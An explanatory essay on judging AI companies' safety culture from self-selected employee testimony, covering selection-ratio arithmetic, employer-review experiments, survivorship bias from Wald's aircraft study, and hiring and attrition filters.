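# How to judge an organization from the employees who choose to speak, with AI companies' safety culture as the case

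## What employee testimony is used to judge, and who gives it

Employee testimony is what an organization's current and former employees tell outsiders about it in resignation essays, interviews, leaks, open letters and hearings. Outsiders rely on it when they judge AI companies because much of what makes such a company careful or careless happens in private. In the autumn of 2026, after several researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom had been fired, journalists and legislators turned to these few people to learn what both firms were like. The speakers were a self-selected sample, meaning a group whose members decided for themselves whether to speak. Such a sample can mislead even when every member tells the truth.

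### Safety culture

The dispute is usually over a company's safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how it handles risk when safety takes time or money. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Their definition requires that safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants. The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear plants, so it also fits other dangerous industries.

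The nuclear experts expected every organization to agree with the definition and say it already worked this way. So they looked for visible signs of attitudes that nobody can see directly, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and whether managers and colleagues respect a person who is careful. They proposed looking for these signs by talking with staff at various levels. Public testimony about AI companies differs from these interviews because employees decide for themselves whether to speak, instead of being chosen by an assessor.

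Outsiders have other material, but little of it covers these points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, graded companies on the safety policies they publish. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 75% for "speak-up culture", largely because its policy offers anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders with concerns, has collected anonymous accounts of the same company. According to these, xAI's safety organization had two or three people for most of 2025, and nobody acted on the safety team's internal warnings about child sexual abuse material. The accounts may be wrong or one-sided, but outsiders could not have learned of such problems from the published policy.

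Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent testers, too, have typically worked from outside, testing models through an external interface without seeing the developer's live internal systems. The exceptions they describe are small. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and a later team spent six days at OpenAI investigating a single incident.

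For now, hardly anyone but insiders sees several other parts of safety culture. One is how a company decides to launch a product. The public gets a release date and perhaps a safety report, but doesn't learn who wanted to wait or how long the testers had. In April 2025, anonymous insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released.

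Employee testimony is also used to judge what happens to objections. The IET's *safety culture*, a briefing from the engineers' professional body, describes workers who know of a hazard but ignore it because a complaint is unlikely to lead to action and may not be welcome. An objection that nobody makes leaves no trace, and when a manager dismisses one in a meeting, the only trace is in the memory of those present.

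Employee testimony is also used to judge whether promised resources arrive. The IAEA's experts wanted enough experienced staff for safety work to go ahead "without undue haste or pressure". A company can announce a safety team with a generous budget, and only the team will know what it received. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, mentions rumors that OpenAI's leadership broke promises to Superalignment, the company's former team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. An outsider would need someone from the team, or a budget record, to confirm those rumors.

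### The kinds of speaker

People reach the public by different routes, and each route has its own pressures.

- A protest resigner quits and says why. Conscience pushes toward speaking, while company shares and agreements not to criticize a former employer pull the other way.
- A dismissed employee has a reputation to defend and less left to lose, and may also want to get even.
- An anonymous source wants the story out and the job kept, and goes quiet when the risk of exposure rises. AIWI records that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages, to work out who had had access to the information.
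- A satisfied current employee has little reason to say anything until somebody attacks the company, and then has a salary and friends to defend.
- The signer of a letter draws courage from the other names, or gives in to colleagues who ask, and endorses wording that somebody else may have written.
- A witness under oath speaks because a court or legislature has called, and risks prosecution for lying, but mostly answers what the questioners choose to ask.

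Witnesses who testify by official invitation can still be self-selected, because legislators tend to invite people who have already spoken out. For example, the speaker of the New York City Council asked Jacob Coxon to appear at a hearing after he had quit Anthropic and publicly warned about AI (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

The best evidence in this area on why people come forward comes from Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), which drew its cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. At least 26 of the 30 had a moral motive, at least ten had a grudge, and eight had some prospect of money. Because these motives overlap, it is often a mistake to ask whether a whistleblower acted from conscience or resentment. At least 13 were discouraged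 by fear of retaliation, and at least 12 by doubt that anyone would act.

These figures describe famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and Beri and Baker do not expect that share to hold for whistleblowers in general. AIWI's collection, by contrast, has six named cases spread over years and sixteen anonymous ones from about twelve months.

### Event claims and prevalence claims

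How self-selection affects the evidence depends on the kind of claim. An event claim is a claim that a particular thing happened, and one good witness or document can establish it. A prevalence claim, such as "Staff are afraid to object", is about how common a view or practice is, so its truth depends on people whom nobody outside has heard.

Four statements from insiders show how the sorting works. The first, from AIWI's anonymous cases, is that a 200-page internal Meta document, approved by the company's lawyers and chief ethicist, allowed chatbots to engage minors in romantic or sensual conversation. This is an event claim with the document attached, so what the document permits is the same even if the leaker was a malcontent or the only person at Meta who minded. Testimony without a document is weaker evidence, because in a company of thousands somebody will have misunderstood almost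 any meeting.

The second is also an event claim, but it covers only the reason OpenAI gave for firing an employee. Tomek Korbak was one of three safety researchers the company fired in the autumn of 2026. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports Korbak's account that the stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR. A record of his conversation with his managers could settle what they told him, but establishing why they decided to fire him would require their own messages from before the decision.

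The third is a prevalence claim. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes an open letter in which the three researchers wrote that the company's communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". This answer concerns why the researchers were fired, and settling that dispute would add little evidence about whether the remaining staff are afraid. Even if OpenAI is right about its reasons, staff could still be frightened, because their fear depends on what they believe about the firings. If OpenAI is wrong, they might still object as freely as before.

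The fourth statement mixes the two kinds. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take the care he thinks necessary (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Part of his claim is about specific events, such as how many days testers had for a given launch and whether anyone asked for more time. Another part is about whether haste is the rule across the company or was limited to the launches Robinson saw. The rest is a judgment about how much care is enough. Robinson's standard is the nuclear power plant, and someone with a different standard could accept all his facts and still disagree.

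Even a large number of reported events can't establish prevalence unless we know how the reports were gathered and selected. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases and xAI for five. These numbers could reflect worse conduct at the two companies, but they could also reflect more staff, more reporters covering them, or AIWI's own choices, since it reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. A staff survey is a better way to get from events to prevalence. Leaked survey results establish an event, which is that a certain number of people gave a certain answer. If most of the staff replied, and did so candidly, the results also come close to establishing prevalence.

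### Honest, placed to know, typical

People arguing about an insider tend to confuse three questions: whether the speaker is honest, was in a position to know, and is typical of the staff. If a company calls a critic disgruntled and a friend vouches for the critic's integrity, they are arguing about honesty. The friend's defense doesn't address how many colleagues agree with the critic.

Robinson's case shows that an employee can seem honest and be well informed without being typical. Nothing in the public reports suggests he was dishonest, and he spoke well of his former colleagues while criticizing the company. He was unusually well placed to know about launches because he had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve of them, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). But he was not typical of the staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI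 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as counting himself "among the longest-tenured employees" after three and a half years, which means that most of the staff had joined after him and had never seen the earlier company he could compare with the present one.

The employees best placed to witness events are often not typical of the workforce. Few people are present when a company decides on a launch, and those who are differ from other employees in rank, tenure and type of work. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and about four fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

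Honest employees can also lack first-hand knowledge of what they describe. The three dismissed researchers could describe their own firing first-hand, but the fear they reported would have spread after they were fired, so they must have inferred it or heard about it from friends who still worked there.

Self-selection mainly affects whether the employees who speak are typical. It therefore greatly weakens claims about how common something is in the organization, but does little to weaken a documented claim that a particular event happened.

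### Odds and likelihood ratios

A little arithmetic makes the difference visible. A probability of 20% means that a claim is true in one case out of five. The same belief in odds is 1 to 4: one chance that the claim is true against four that it is false. In general, for a probability p,

odds = p / (1 − p).

Odds are convenient because new evidence changes them by simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

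The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence, however dramatic, gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim.

Suppose the event claim is that an invented company with 1,000 employees skipped a required safety test before a launch. An outsider initially gives the claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. Then an engineer says publicly that the company skipped the test. Suppose the chance of hearing such a statement is 30% if the claim is true and 3% if it is false, through malice or misunderstanding. The likelihood ratio is 30/3 = 10. Multiplying the initial odds by 10 gives 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If the outsider had started at 1%, the same statement would have raised the probability to only about 9%.

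Suppose the engineer also produces the release checklist, and the entry for that test is blank. Such a page is hard to get even when the claim is true, so the chance of seeing both the statement and the page might be 10%. If the claim is false, the chance might be 0.1%. The ratio rises to 100, so the original odds of 1 to 4 become 100 to 4, a probability of 96%.

By contrast, one employee's testimony can be weak evidence of how many others share the same view. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that 600 of the 1,000 employees believe safety loses out to the schedule, or that only 100 do. One employee then says publicly that it does. The chance that at least one critic would speak up within a year might be 99% if there are 600 critics and 90% if there are 100. The likelihood ratio is 99/90 = 1.1, so the probability that there are 600 critics rises from 50% to only about 52%.

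## How the decision to speak distorts the picture

One critic's statement is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. Counting the two sides after more employees have spoken will also mislead if critics are more likely to speak than their colleagues. A simple model gives the size of the error.

### The speaking-rate model

Take the invented company with 1,000 employees again, and call an employee a critic if he or she believes that safety loses out to the schedule. Let p be the share of staff who are critics. A group's speaking rate is the share of its members who state their view publicly. Critics speak at rate a and everyone else at rate b, so the share of critics among the speakers is

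q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are critics. If 5% of the critics and 0.5% of the others speak, an outsider would hear from 10 critics and 4 others. Critics would make up 71% of the speakers but only 20% of the staff.

Outsiders face this problem in reverse, since they can count the speakers and want to know about the staff. Dividing the critics who speak by the others who speak gives the formula in odds:

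odds of p = odds of q ÷ (a/b).

The selection ratio, a/b, is the rate at which critics speak divided by the rate at which everyone else does. Here it is 5% divided by 0.5%, or 10. Among the speakers, the ratio of critics to others is 10 to 4, or 2.5. Dividing 2.5 by the selection ratio gives 0.25, or one critic for every four other employees, so critics make up 20% of all employees.

The calculation works only because the example supplied the ratio. Someone who has only the 14 speakers can get almost any answer by assuming a different one:

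| Selection ratio | Critics among 1,000 staff | Share of critics who spoke | Share of others who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 833 (83%) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 714 (71%) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 455 (45%) | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 200 (20%) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 77 (8%) | 13% | 0.4% |

Every row fits the same 10 critics and 4 others, and none of the speaking rates looks absurd, so it is hard to rule out many rows. Without any assumption about the rates, the share of critics could be anywhere from 1% to 99.6%. These worst-case bounds hold whatever the unheard people think.

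Much of the public argument about insiders is about how readily critics speak compared with contented employees. People who call a few critics "the tip of the iceberg" assume that critics seldom speak, so each one stands for many. Those who call them "a vocal minority" assume that critics speak readily and contented employees don't bother. Either side could be right about a given company, but neither can prove it by pointing to the employees who spoke.

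More speakers wouldn't settle the argument, because they would reduce only the error due to chance. At a company ten times as large, 100 critics and 40 others might speak, and the percentages in the table would be the same. With only 14 speakers, the error due to chance is considerable. Even if the rates in the example never changed, 7 critics and 6 others might easily speak in one year, and 13 critics and 2 others in another. With a ratio of 10, the first count implies that 10% of the staff are critics and the second implies 39%.

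The ratio also has to cover every step between an employee holding an opinion and the public hearing it. If critics are twice as likely as their colleagues to contact a reporter, and the reporter is five times as likely to publish what a critic says, the overall ratio is 2 × 5 = 10. An outsider who counts only the first step will use a ratio of 2 and conclude from the 14 speakers that 56% of the staff are critics. A group that collects insiders' accounts and publishes only some of them adds a similar step.

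Dividing employees into critics and others also hides how strongly each critic objects. Suppose that 40 of the 200 critics are alarmed and 160 are mildly worried. If 20% of the alarmed critics and 1.25% of the worried ones speak, the public hears from 8 alarmed critics and 2 worried ones. Overall, 5% of critics still speak, but four fifths of those who speak are alarmed, compared with one fifth of all critics. So self-selection can exaggerate both the number of critics and how strongly the typical critic objects.

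### When praise is easier than criticism

Outsiders should not always discount criticism, because the selection ratio can be below 1. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 employees are critics but only 0.5% of them dare to speak, while 2% of the 400 others praise the company in public. The public hears from 3 critics and 8 admirers, so critics are 27% of the speakers but 60% of the staff. An outsider who assumed the earlier ratio of 10 would adjust the 27% down to about 4%, which is even further from the true share.

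Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people from criticizing a company, hold back critics but not admirers. Owning shares in the company has the same effect. Managers can also ask employees for praise. Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, prohibits companies from paying for reviews but lets them encourage staff to write them.

The ratio of people with a complaint to people without one also varies by the kind of statement. Resignation essays probably come mostly from people with a complaint, while signed posts by current employees probably come mostly from people without one. If a reader combines the two, the overall ratio depends on how many of each they happen to see.

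Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the company in the first example frightens its staff by firing someone. Critics grow from 20% to 40% of the staff, but the share of critics who speak falls from 5% to 1%, while 0.5% of the others still speak. The number of public critics falls from 10 to 4, alongside 3 other speakers, so critics drop from 71% to 57% of those who speak in a year when discontent doubled. If OpenAI's remaining staff are as afraid to speak as the three dismissed researchers alleged, a quiet period after the firings would be poor evidence that they are content.

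### Measurements from employer reviews

Measuring a selection ratio requires hearing from people who would normally have kept quiet, and employer reviews offer a rare chance to do that. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021) compared reviews that people wrote unprompted with reviews that Glassdoor had induced. They then ran an experiment in which some people had no choice about reviewing.

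Glassdoor gives people with middling opinions a reason to write reviews by restricting access. After first-time visitors have looked at three items, such as salaries or reviews, they must contribute something themselves to see more. In an earlier draft of the paper, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues analyzed 188,623 reviews that Americans wrote of their current employers between 2013 and 2016. One-star ratings made up 6.4% of the reviews induced this way and 8.3% of the voluntary ones, while five-star ratings made up 26.2% and 30.9%, respectively. After adjustment for the reviewers' age, sex, education and tenure, and for employer size, voluntary reviewers were still 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five.

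The two extremes nearly cancelled out, so the average voluntary rating was only 0.035 stars higher than the average induced rating, but some industries changed rank. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the induced reviews and below it in the voluntary ones, and investment banking and insurance also swapped places. An average can therefore look sound even when the comparisons drawn from it are wrong.

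If the induced reviews reflected what employees in general think, the speaking-rate model, with one-star reviewers as the critics, would give a selection ratio of about 1.3. The ratio for five-star reviewers would be about the same. Both are small next to a ratio of 10, but they probably understate the distortion, because visitors could leave the site instead of writing a review, so the induced reviewers were also self-selected. Some of the "voluntary" reviewers had also met the restriction on an earlier visit, which would make the two groups more alike.

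Even the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Andrew Chamberlain, a co-author of the paper who worked at Glassdoor, had published a separate analysis of more than 116,000 reviews from the same years. In *Give to Get* (2017), he matched reviewers who had faced the restriction with similar ones who had not. The restriction cut one-star reviews by 3.6 percentage points and five-star reviews by 2.1. In both analyses, volunteers were more extreme than induced reviewers. But Chamberlain's figures imply that volunteers were also slightly harsher on average, by roughly 0.06 stars, while in the larger sample they were slightly kinder.

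The experiment gave better evidence about employees who stay silent. Marinescu and colleagues recruited 639 employed Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered them 20 cents for a short survey. They randomly assigned some to a group that could decline to review their main employer and still be paid. The rest had to write a review to be paid, and all of them did, so their ratings show what a group like this thinks without self-selection.

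Without any further incentive, two thirds of the people who had a choice agreed to write a review. Their ratings averaged about 3.4 stars, against 4.0 in the group that had to review, a gap of 0.57. Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?*, a summary of the research, also puts the gap at just over half a star. (The draft's text gives a much lower voluntary average of 2.3 stars, which is what one gets by counting everyone who declined as zero.)

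Selection alone can't account for a gap this large. If the full group would have averaged 4.0 and the two thirds who volunteered averaged 3.4, the third who declined would have needed to average more than five stars, which the scale doesn't allow. Some of the gap must come from chance differences between two small groups, or from people giving different ratings because they had a choice. The comparison uses only 90 reviews, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 star. The experiment is decent evidence that the people who declined were happier with their employers, but only weak evidence of how much happier they were.

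The two versions of the paper also describe the experiment differently. In the draft, voluntary reviews were more negative but not more polarized, and Marinescu and colleagues suggested that Glassdoor has more glowing reviews because employers there can encourage them. The abstract of the published version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, reports that voluntary reviews were more extreme. The safest reading is that volunteers differ from other employees, but how they differ depends on who is asking and where.

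The experiment also tested remedies. An extra 15 cents raised the share who agreed to review from 67% to 84%, while an extra 5 cents made no difference. Asking people to consider how a review would help others raised the share to about 82%. With either the larger payment or the request, Marinescu and colleagues could no longer detect a bias in the ratings, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

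The request seems to have worked partly by luck. It lowered the average rating by about a third of a star among people who had to write a review, perhaps because they didn't want to mislead anyone into taking a bad job. Among people who had a choice, it drew in more satisfied employees, which raised the average by about as much. The statistical evidence for each effect is weak. Still, an appeal for testimony can change what people say as well as who says it, and an average may look right only because two errors offset each other.

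### Why testimony about safety may be more distorted

Rating an employer takes a few minutes and carries little risk. People who publicly criticize an AI company's safety practices can lose jobs, friends or money, so far fewer do it. The selection ratio can be larger when fewer people speak, because no group's speaking rate can exceed 100%. If two thirds of a group speak, as in the experiment, and a fifth of the group are critics, the ratio can't be higher than about 1.7 even if every critic speaks. In the invented company, only 1.4% of the staff speak, and a ratio of 30 or 100 is possible. So we can't assume that testimony about safety is distorted as little as employer reviews are.

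The high risk of speaking could make critics either overrepresented or underrepresented among the employees who speak. They may be overrepresented if the most determined critics speak anyway while contented colleagues see no reason to attract attention. But the risk may fall almost entirely on critics, since employees aren't fired for praising their employer, and in that case critics would be underrepresented.

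A star rating combines pay, hours, colleagues and prospects into one number, so an employee can rate a company highly and still think its last launch was reckless, or rate it poorly because of a bad manager even though it tests its products with great care. If job satisfaction affects who posts a review, that would distort an estimate of safety concerns only to the extent that satisfaction and safety concerns are correlated. The review studies do establish that people who volunteer an opinion can differ from those who don't, even when speaking takes little effort and carries little risk.

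### Whether people allow for the missing voices

Laboratory experiments suggest that many listeners don't automatically account for the people they haven't heard from, even when doing so is easy. If they did, these distortions would matter little.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added enough that disagreed to make three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they could start. So someone who guessed "above" could work out that every hidden number was below 100, and that 70 was the best estimate for each.

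In one task the first number was 150. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and withheld two numbers. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 lowers the average to 110. The median participant answered 120, halfway between the two. A control group also saw the two 70s, and its median answer was 110.

Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 means fully accounting for the hidden numbers and 1 means simply averaging the visible ones. The mean score was 0.49, but this doesn't mean that most people made half the correction. Enke classed 150 of the 224 participants across three versions of the task as not even approximately correct. Of those 150, 51 (23% of all participants) ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely, and most of the rest were inconsistent from one task to the next. Among participants who followed a stable method, 87% either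 got it exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers altogether.

Participants went wrong mainly because they didn't think of the hidden numbers. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above or all below 100, almost 80% of participants knew it. A one-line hint to also pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Making the visible numbers easier to average also lowered the score, by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the hidden ones were no easier to infer, apparently because participants had more attention to spare. People who had done six earlier tasks and learned the right answers still made the same error afterwards.

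An experiment at New York University gave people much longer to learn. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, had 134 participants vote for either a risky project or a safe one in each of 100 rounds. Two computers also voted, and the majority decided. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only in rounds when the majority chose it. For 68 of them, the computers voted at random. For the other 66, the computers voted for the risky project whenever it was good, but only a third of the time when it was bad. This group therefore saw the risky project mostly when it was good, much as an outsider hears from employees mostly when they have a complaint.

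The risky project was good in about 26% of the second group's rounds, but in 56% of the rounds where members saw the result. When asked afterwards for the true chance, they answered 48% on average. The group with random computers, which saw an unbiased sample, answered 31% when the truth was 25%. Only three of the 66 could explain the right approach, which was to look just at the rounds their own vote had decided, where the risky project was always bad.

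Participants corrected for the bias a little, without understanding why. The median participant gave four to five times as much weight to results that their own vote had brought about as to other results. But their vote decided the result in only a third of rounds, and their choices stayed closer to ignoring the bias completely than to the right answer. The naive choice also earned about 94% of what the best choice would have, so people with more at stake might have thought harder.

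*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results. The error grew when those others were more sophisticated. Sophisticated investors take on fewer bad projects, so people who judge untried projects by the ones they see become even more overoptimistic.

People can recognize selection when someone raises it. Marinescu and colleagues asked another 101 people on Mechanical Turk who was likely to post a review of an employer. The respondents correctly expected employees with very good or bad experiences to post more than those with moderate ones, and they considered the moderate reviews more representative. This fits with Enke's finding that a hint helps, and it suggests that someone reading about a resignation may understand the problem and still not think of it, especially when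 the allegations are complicated enough to take up all the reader's attention.

In a dispute over an AI company, the company can supply the hint itself by pointing out how few of its employees have complained. But Enke's participants knew the rule that hid the numbers, so once they remembered that some were missing, they could fill in 70. An outsider who remembers the silent employees still has to choose a selection ratio, and the company and its critics both have an interest in that choice.

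## How hiring and departures change who is left to ask

The speaking-rate model takes a company's staff as given and covers only which of them speak. But the share of critics on the staff can change without anyone changing their mind, because some people refuse to join and others leave. Ignoring this leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from those who remain after some have dropped out. The best-known example concerns aircraft in the Second World War.

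### Wald's missing planes

Around 1943, Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's wartime Statistical Research Group, wrote eight memoranda on how likely a hit was to bring down a plane. The Center for Naval Analyses published them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. Wald knew how many planes had gone out, how many had come back, and how many hits each returning plane had taken, but he had no record of the hits on the lost planes.

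Wald assumed that enemy fire caused every loss, so any plane that escaped being hit came home. In the simplest version he also assumed that a plane had the same chance, q, of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken. Then he imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane returned with all its hits. A plane survives two real hits with probability q², so if 20 planes came back with two real hits, 20/q² would have come back with two dummy hits. Adding up such figures for every number of hits must give the total number of planes hit at least once. With N planes sent out and S₁, S₂ and so on returning with one hit, two hits and so on,

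S₁/q + S₂/q² + … + Sₙ/qⁿ = N − S₀.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman explains Wald's method with an example that Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego took from him for their 1984 guide to his memoranda. Of 400 planes, 320 return undamaged, and 32, 20, 4, 2 and 2 return with one, two, three, four and five hits, respectively. The other 20 don't return. Under the method's assumptions, each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down, and about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down at the first hit.

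To find the weak parts of a plane, Wald compared each part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of all hits:

chance of surviving a hit on a part = q × (share of hits on returning planes ÷ share of all hits).

Returning planes can't supply the share of all hits. Wald pointed out that if every hit on them were in one area, there would be two possible explanations: the enemy never hit the other areas, or every plane hit there went down. He needed outside information about where bullets land, either from the known spread of the guns or from a test with dummy bullets. In another invented example, also with q = 0.85, he assumed that hits were spread in proportion to surface area:

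| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The engines have fewer hits than their size would predict because many of the planes hit there never came back.

Casselman found no sign in the memoranda of the advice Wald gives in the popular story, in which generals want to armor the parts with the most holes, Wald tells them to armor the engines instead, and they agree. At first he also found very little evidence for the rest of the story, but he later learned of a 1980 note by W. Allen Wallis, a member of the research group, that confirms part of it. According to Wallis, the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and Wald had good evidence that hits were spread evenly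 over the planes. There is still no record of a confrontation, or of anyone moving armor because of Wald. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the famous picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who put made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005.

The popular version also makes the inference look easier than it was. A lack of holes suggests a weak spot only if we know that bullets landed there. Wald was careful about his other assumptions too. When he let the damage from each hit vary within set limits, he got a range instead of a single answer. In one example, the chance of surviving a first hit was between 0.84 and 0.97.

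### Joining, staying and speaking

The public hears from a current employee only if that person joined the company, stayed and decided to speak. People who leave can still speak, whereas the planes lost in the classic example of survivorship bias could not be examined.

Occupational health researchers have long dealt with the first two steps. The review *Healthy worker effect phenomenon* describes how employers turn away people in poor health, and how workers with health problems tend to change jobs or retire early. The people still at work can therefore look healthy even if the work is harmful. Similarly, the people still at an AI company can look content even if its conduct drives worried people away.

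Suppose 20,000 people are qualified to work at the invented company, and half of them are worried about how it handles safety. If 3% of the worried people and 7% of the others join, the company starts with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are worried. Each year 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the rest leave. The company hires no replacements, and neither its conduct nor anyone's opinion changes.

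| Year | Staff at the start | Worried staff | People who leave | Worried people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 160 | 90 (56%) |
| 2 | 840 | 210 (25%) | 126 | 63 (50%) |
| 3 | 714 | 147 (21%) | 101 | 44 (44%) |

A staff survey at the start of each year would show the share of worried employees falling from 30% to 25% to 21%, and management could present this as progress. Someone who interviewed the people who left in the first year would find that most were worried, and could present this as a crisis. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would show that the company had changed. Exit interviews would also find less worry over time, because fewer worried employees would remain at the company.

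A steady survey result can hide a real decline. After the first year's departures, 210 of the 840 remaining employees are worried. If the next survey still found 30% worried, that would be 252 people, so 42 of the 630 who had been content, or one in fifteen, must have become worried during the year.

Now suppose that, at the start of the third year, worried employees are ten times as likely as their colleagues to speak publicly. Worried people would be 50% of those qualified, 30% of those hired, 21% of those still there and about 72% of those who speak, even though nobody had changed their mind. An outsider who corrected perfectly for who speaks would arrive at 21%, the right figure for current staff, but would still know little about how the company looks to people who could have worked there or used to.

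People leave for reasons other than protest, and the example allows for that by having contented people leave too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) covers Lilian Weng, who left Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she had co-founded, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health. Days later, she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI, her former employer. We would be guessing if we counted her as a critic of Thinking Machines Lab or an admirer of OpenAI.

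### Responsible employees at an irresponsible company

If hiring and departures can change the staff's opinions this much, the staff's good character may be a poor guide to how the company behaves. Vojta Kovarik makes a version of this argument in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025). He imagines a company that must choose between an option with a 10% chance of destroying the world and no benefit, and one that is certain to lose it 20% of its market share. If the company follows only its financial interests, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so it would rather take a 10% chance of losing everything than certainly lose 20% of its market share. Kovarik argues that it might take the gamble even if every employee would prefer the safer option.

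Selective hiring is one of his explanations. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and qualified people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so they are right on average. If only people with estimates below 5% join, the staff will sincerely put the risk at 2.5% on average. A survey that got honest answers from the whole staff would measure their opinion exactly but still give a bad estimate of the risk.

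Kovarik's other explanations don't require the company to hire people who underestimate the risk. If the company replaces anyone who objects, employees who understand the danger may each conclude that objecting achieves nothing, although together they could stop the plan. If recognizing the danger requires three facts and a different team knows each one, nobody may put them together. Kovarik thinks companies can adopt such habits because they are profitable, without anyone plotting it. He offers the list as proof that such a company could exist, and says he doesn't know how much each mechanism matters at real companies.

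A reader of the essay suggested that employees may instead accept a risky decision because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. These employees would agree with the company after considering the risk, so nothing would need to override their preferences. Kovarik saw a danger in his own argument, because whenever an investigation finds no selective hiring, someone can say that it happens more indirectly. The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat decent employees as proof that a company is careful, but it is not evidence that any particular company is careless.

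The most informative reply came from leogao, an OpenAI employee, who said that selective hiring is very real. Leogao said many people who worry about human extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave, in large part because they become very stressed. In leogao's view, most of the staff saw their work as just a job, the vast majority did not take the extinction risk seriously, and probably most did not truly take seriously the prospect of AI that could match people at most work.

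Leogao's reply fits the joining and staying filters well, but it is one insider's estimate. It begins with "my guess" and gives no count. An employee's impression of thousands of colleagues also depends heavily on which teams they deal with, and leogao had passed through the same filters by joining and staying. Leogao could know several of the people who left, so the reply is better evidence that such departures happen than of how common the departures or the lack of concern are.

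Leogao disagreed with Kovarik on two points. Leogao thought that keeping teams apart probably wasn't a big part of the explanation, because big companies have trouble getting teams to talk to each other anyway. Leogao also said that OpenAI hadn't really fired people for caring about extinction risk, apart from one complicated case, and that most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy and had chosen to go. (Leogao said this before OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026.) Another reader objected that a company that puts off worried applicants and sidelines worried employees is in effect filtering them out. Whether that counts as the company's doing matters for blame, but the remaining staff are less worried either way.

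If leogao is right that most colleagues had no strong views, their silence doesn't mean they think the company's precautions against extinction risk are adequate. They may never have thought much about the risk.

### Following the people who joined together

The remedy is to follow a joining cohort, meaning everyone who joined in a given period, and to keep asking its members the same questions even after they leave. In the example, surveying the original 1,000 after two years would find 147 worried people among the 714 who had stayed and 153 among the 286 who had left. That is 300 out of 1,000, the same 30% as at the start, which is correct because nothing at the company has changed. Comparing this year's staff with last year's would have shown a fall in the share who were worried.

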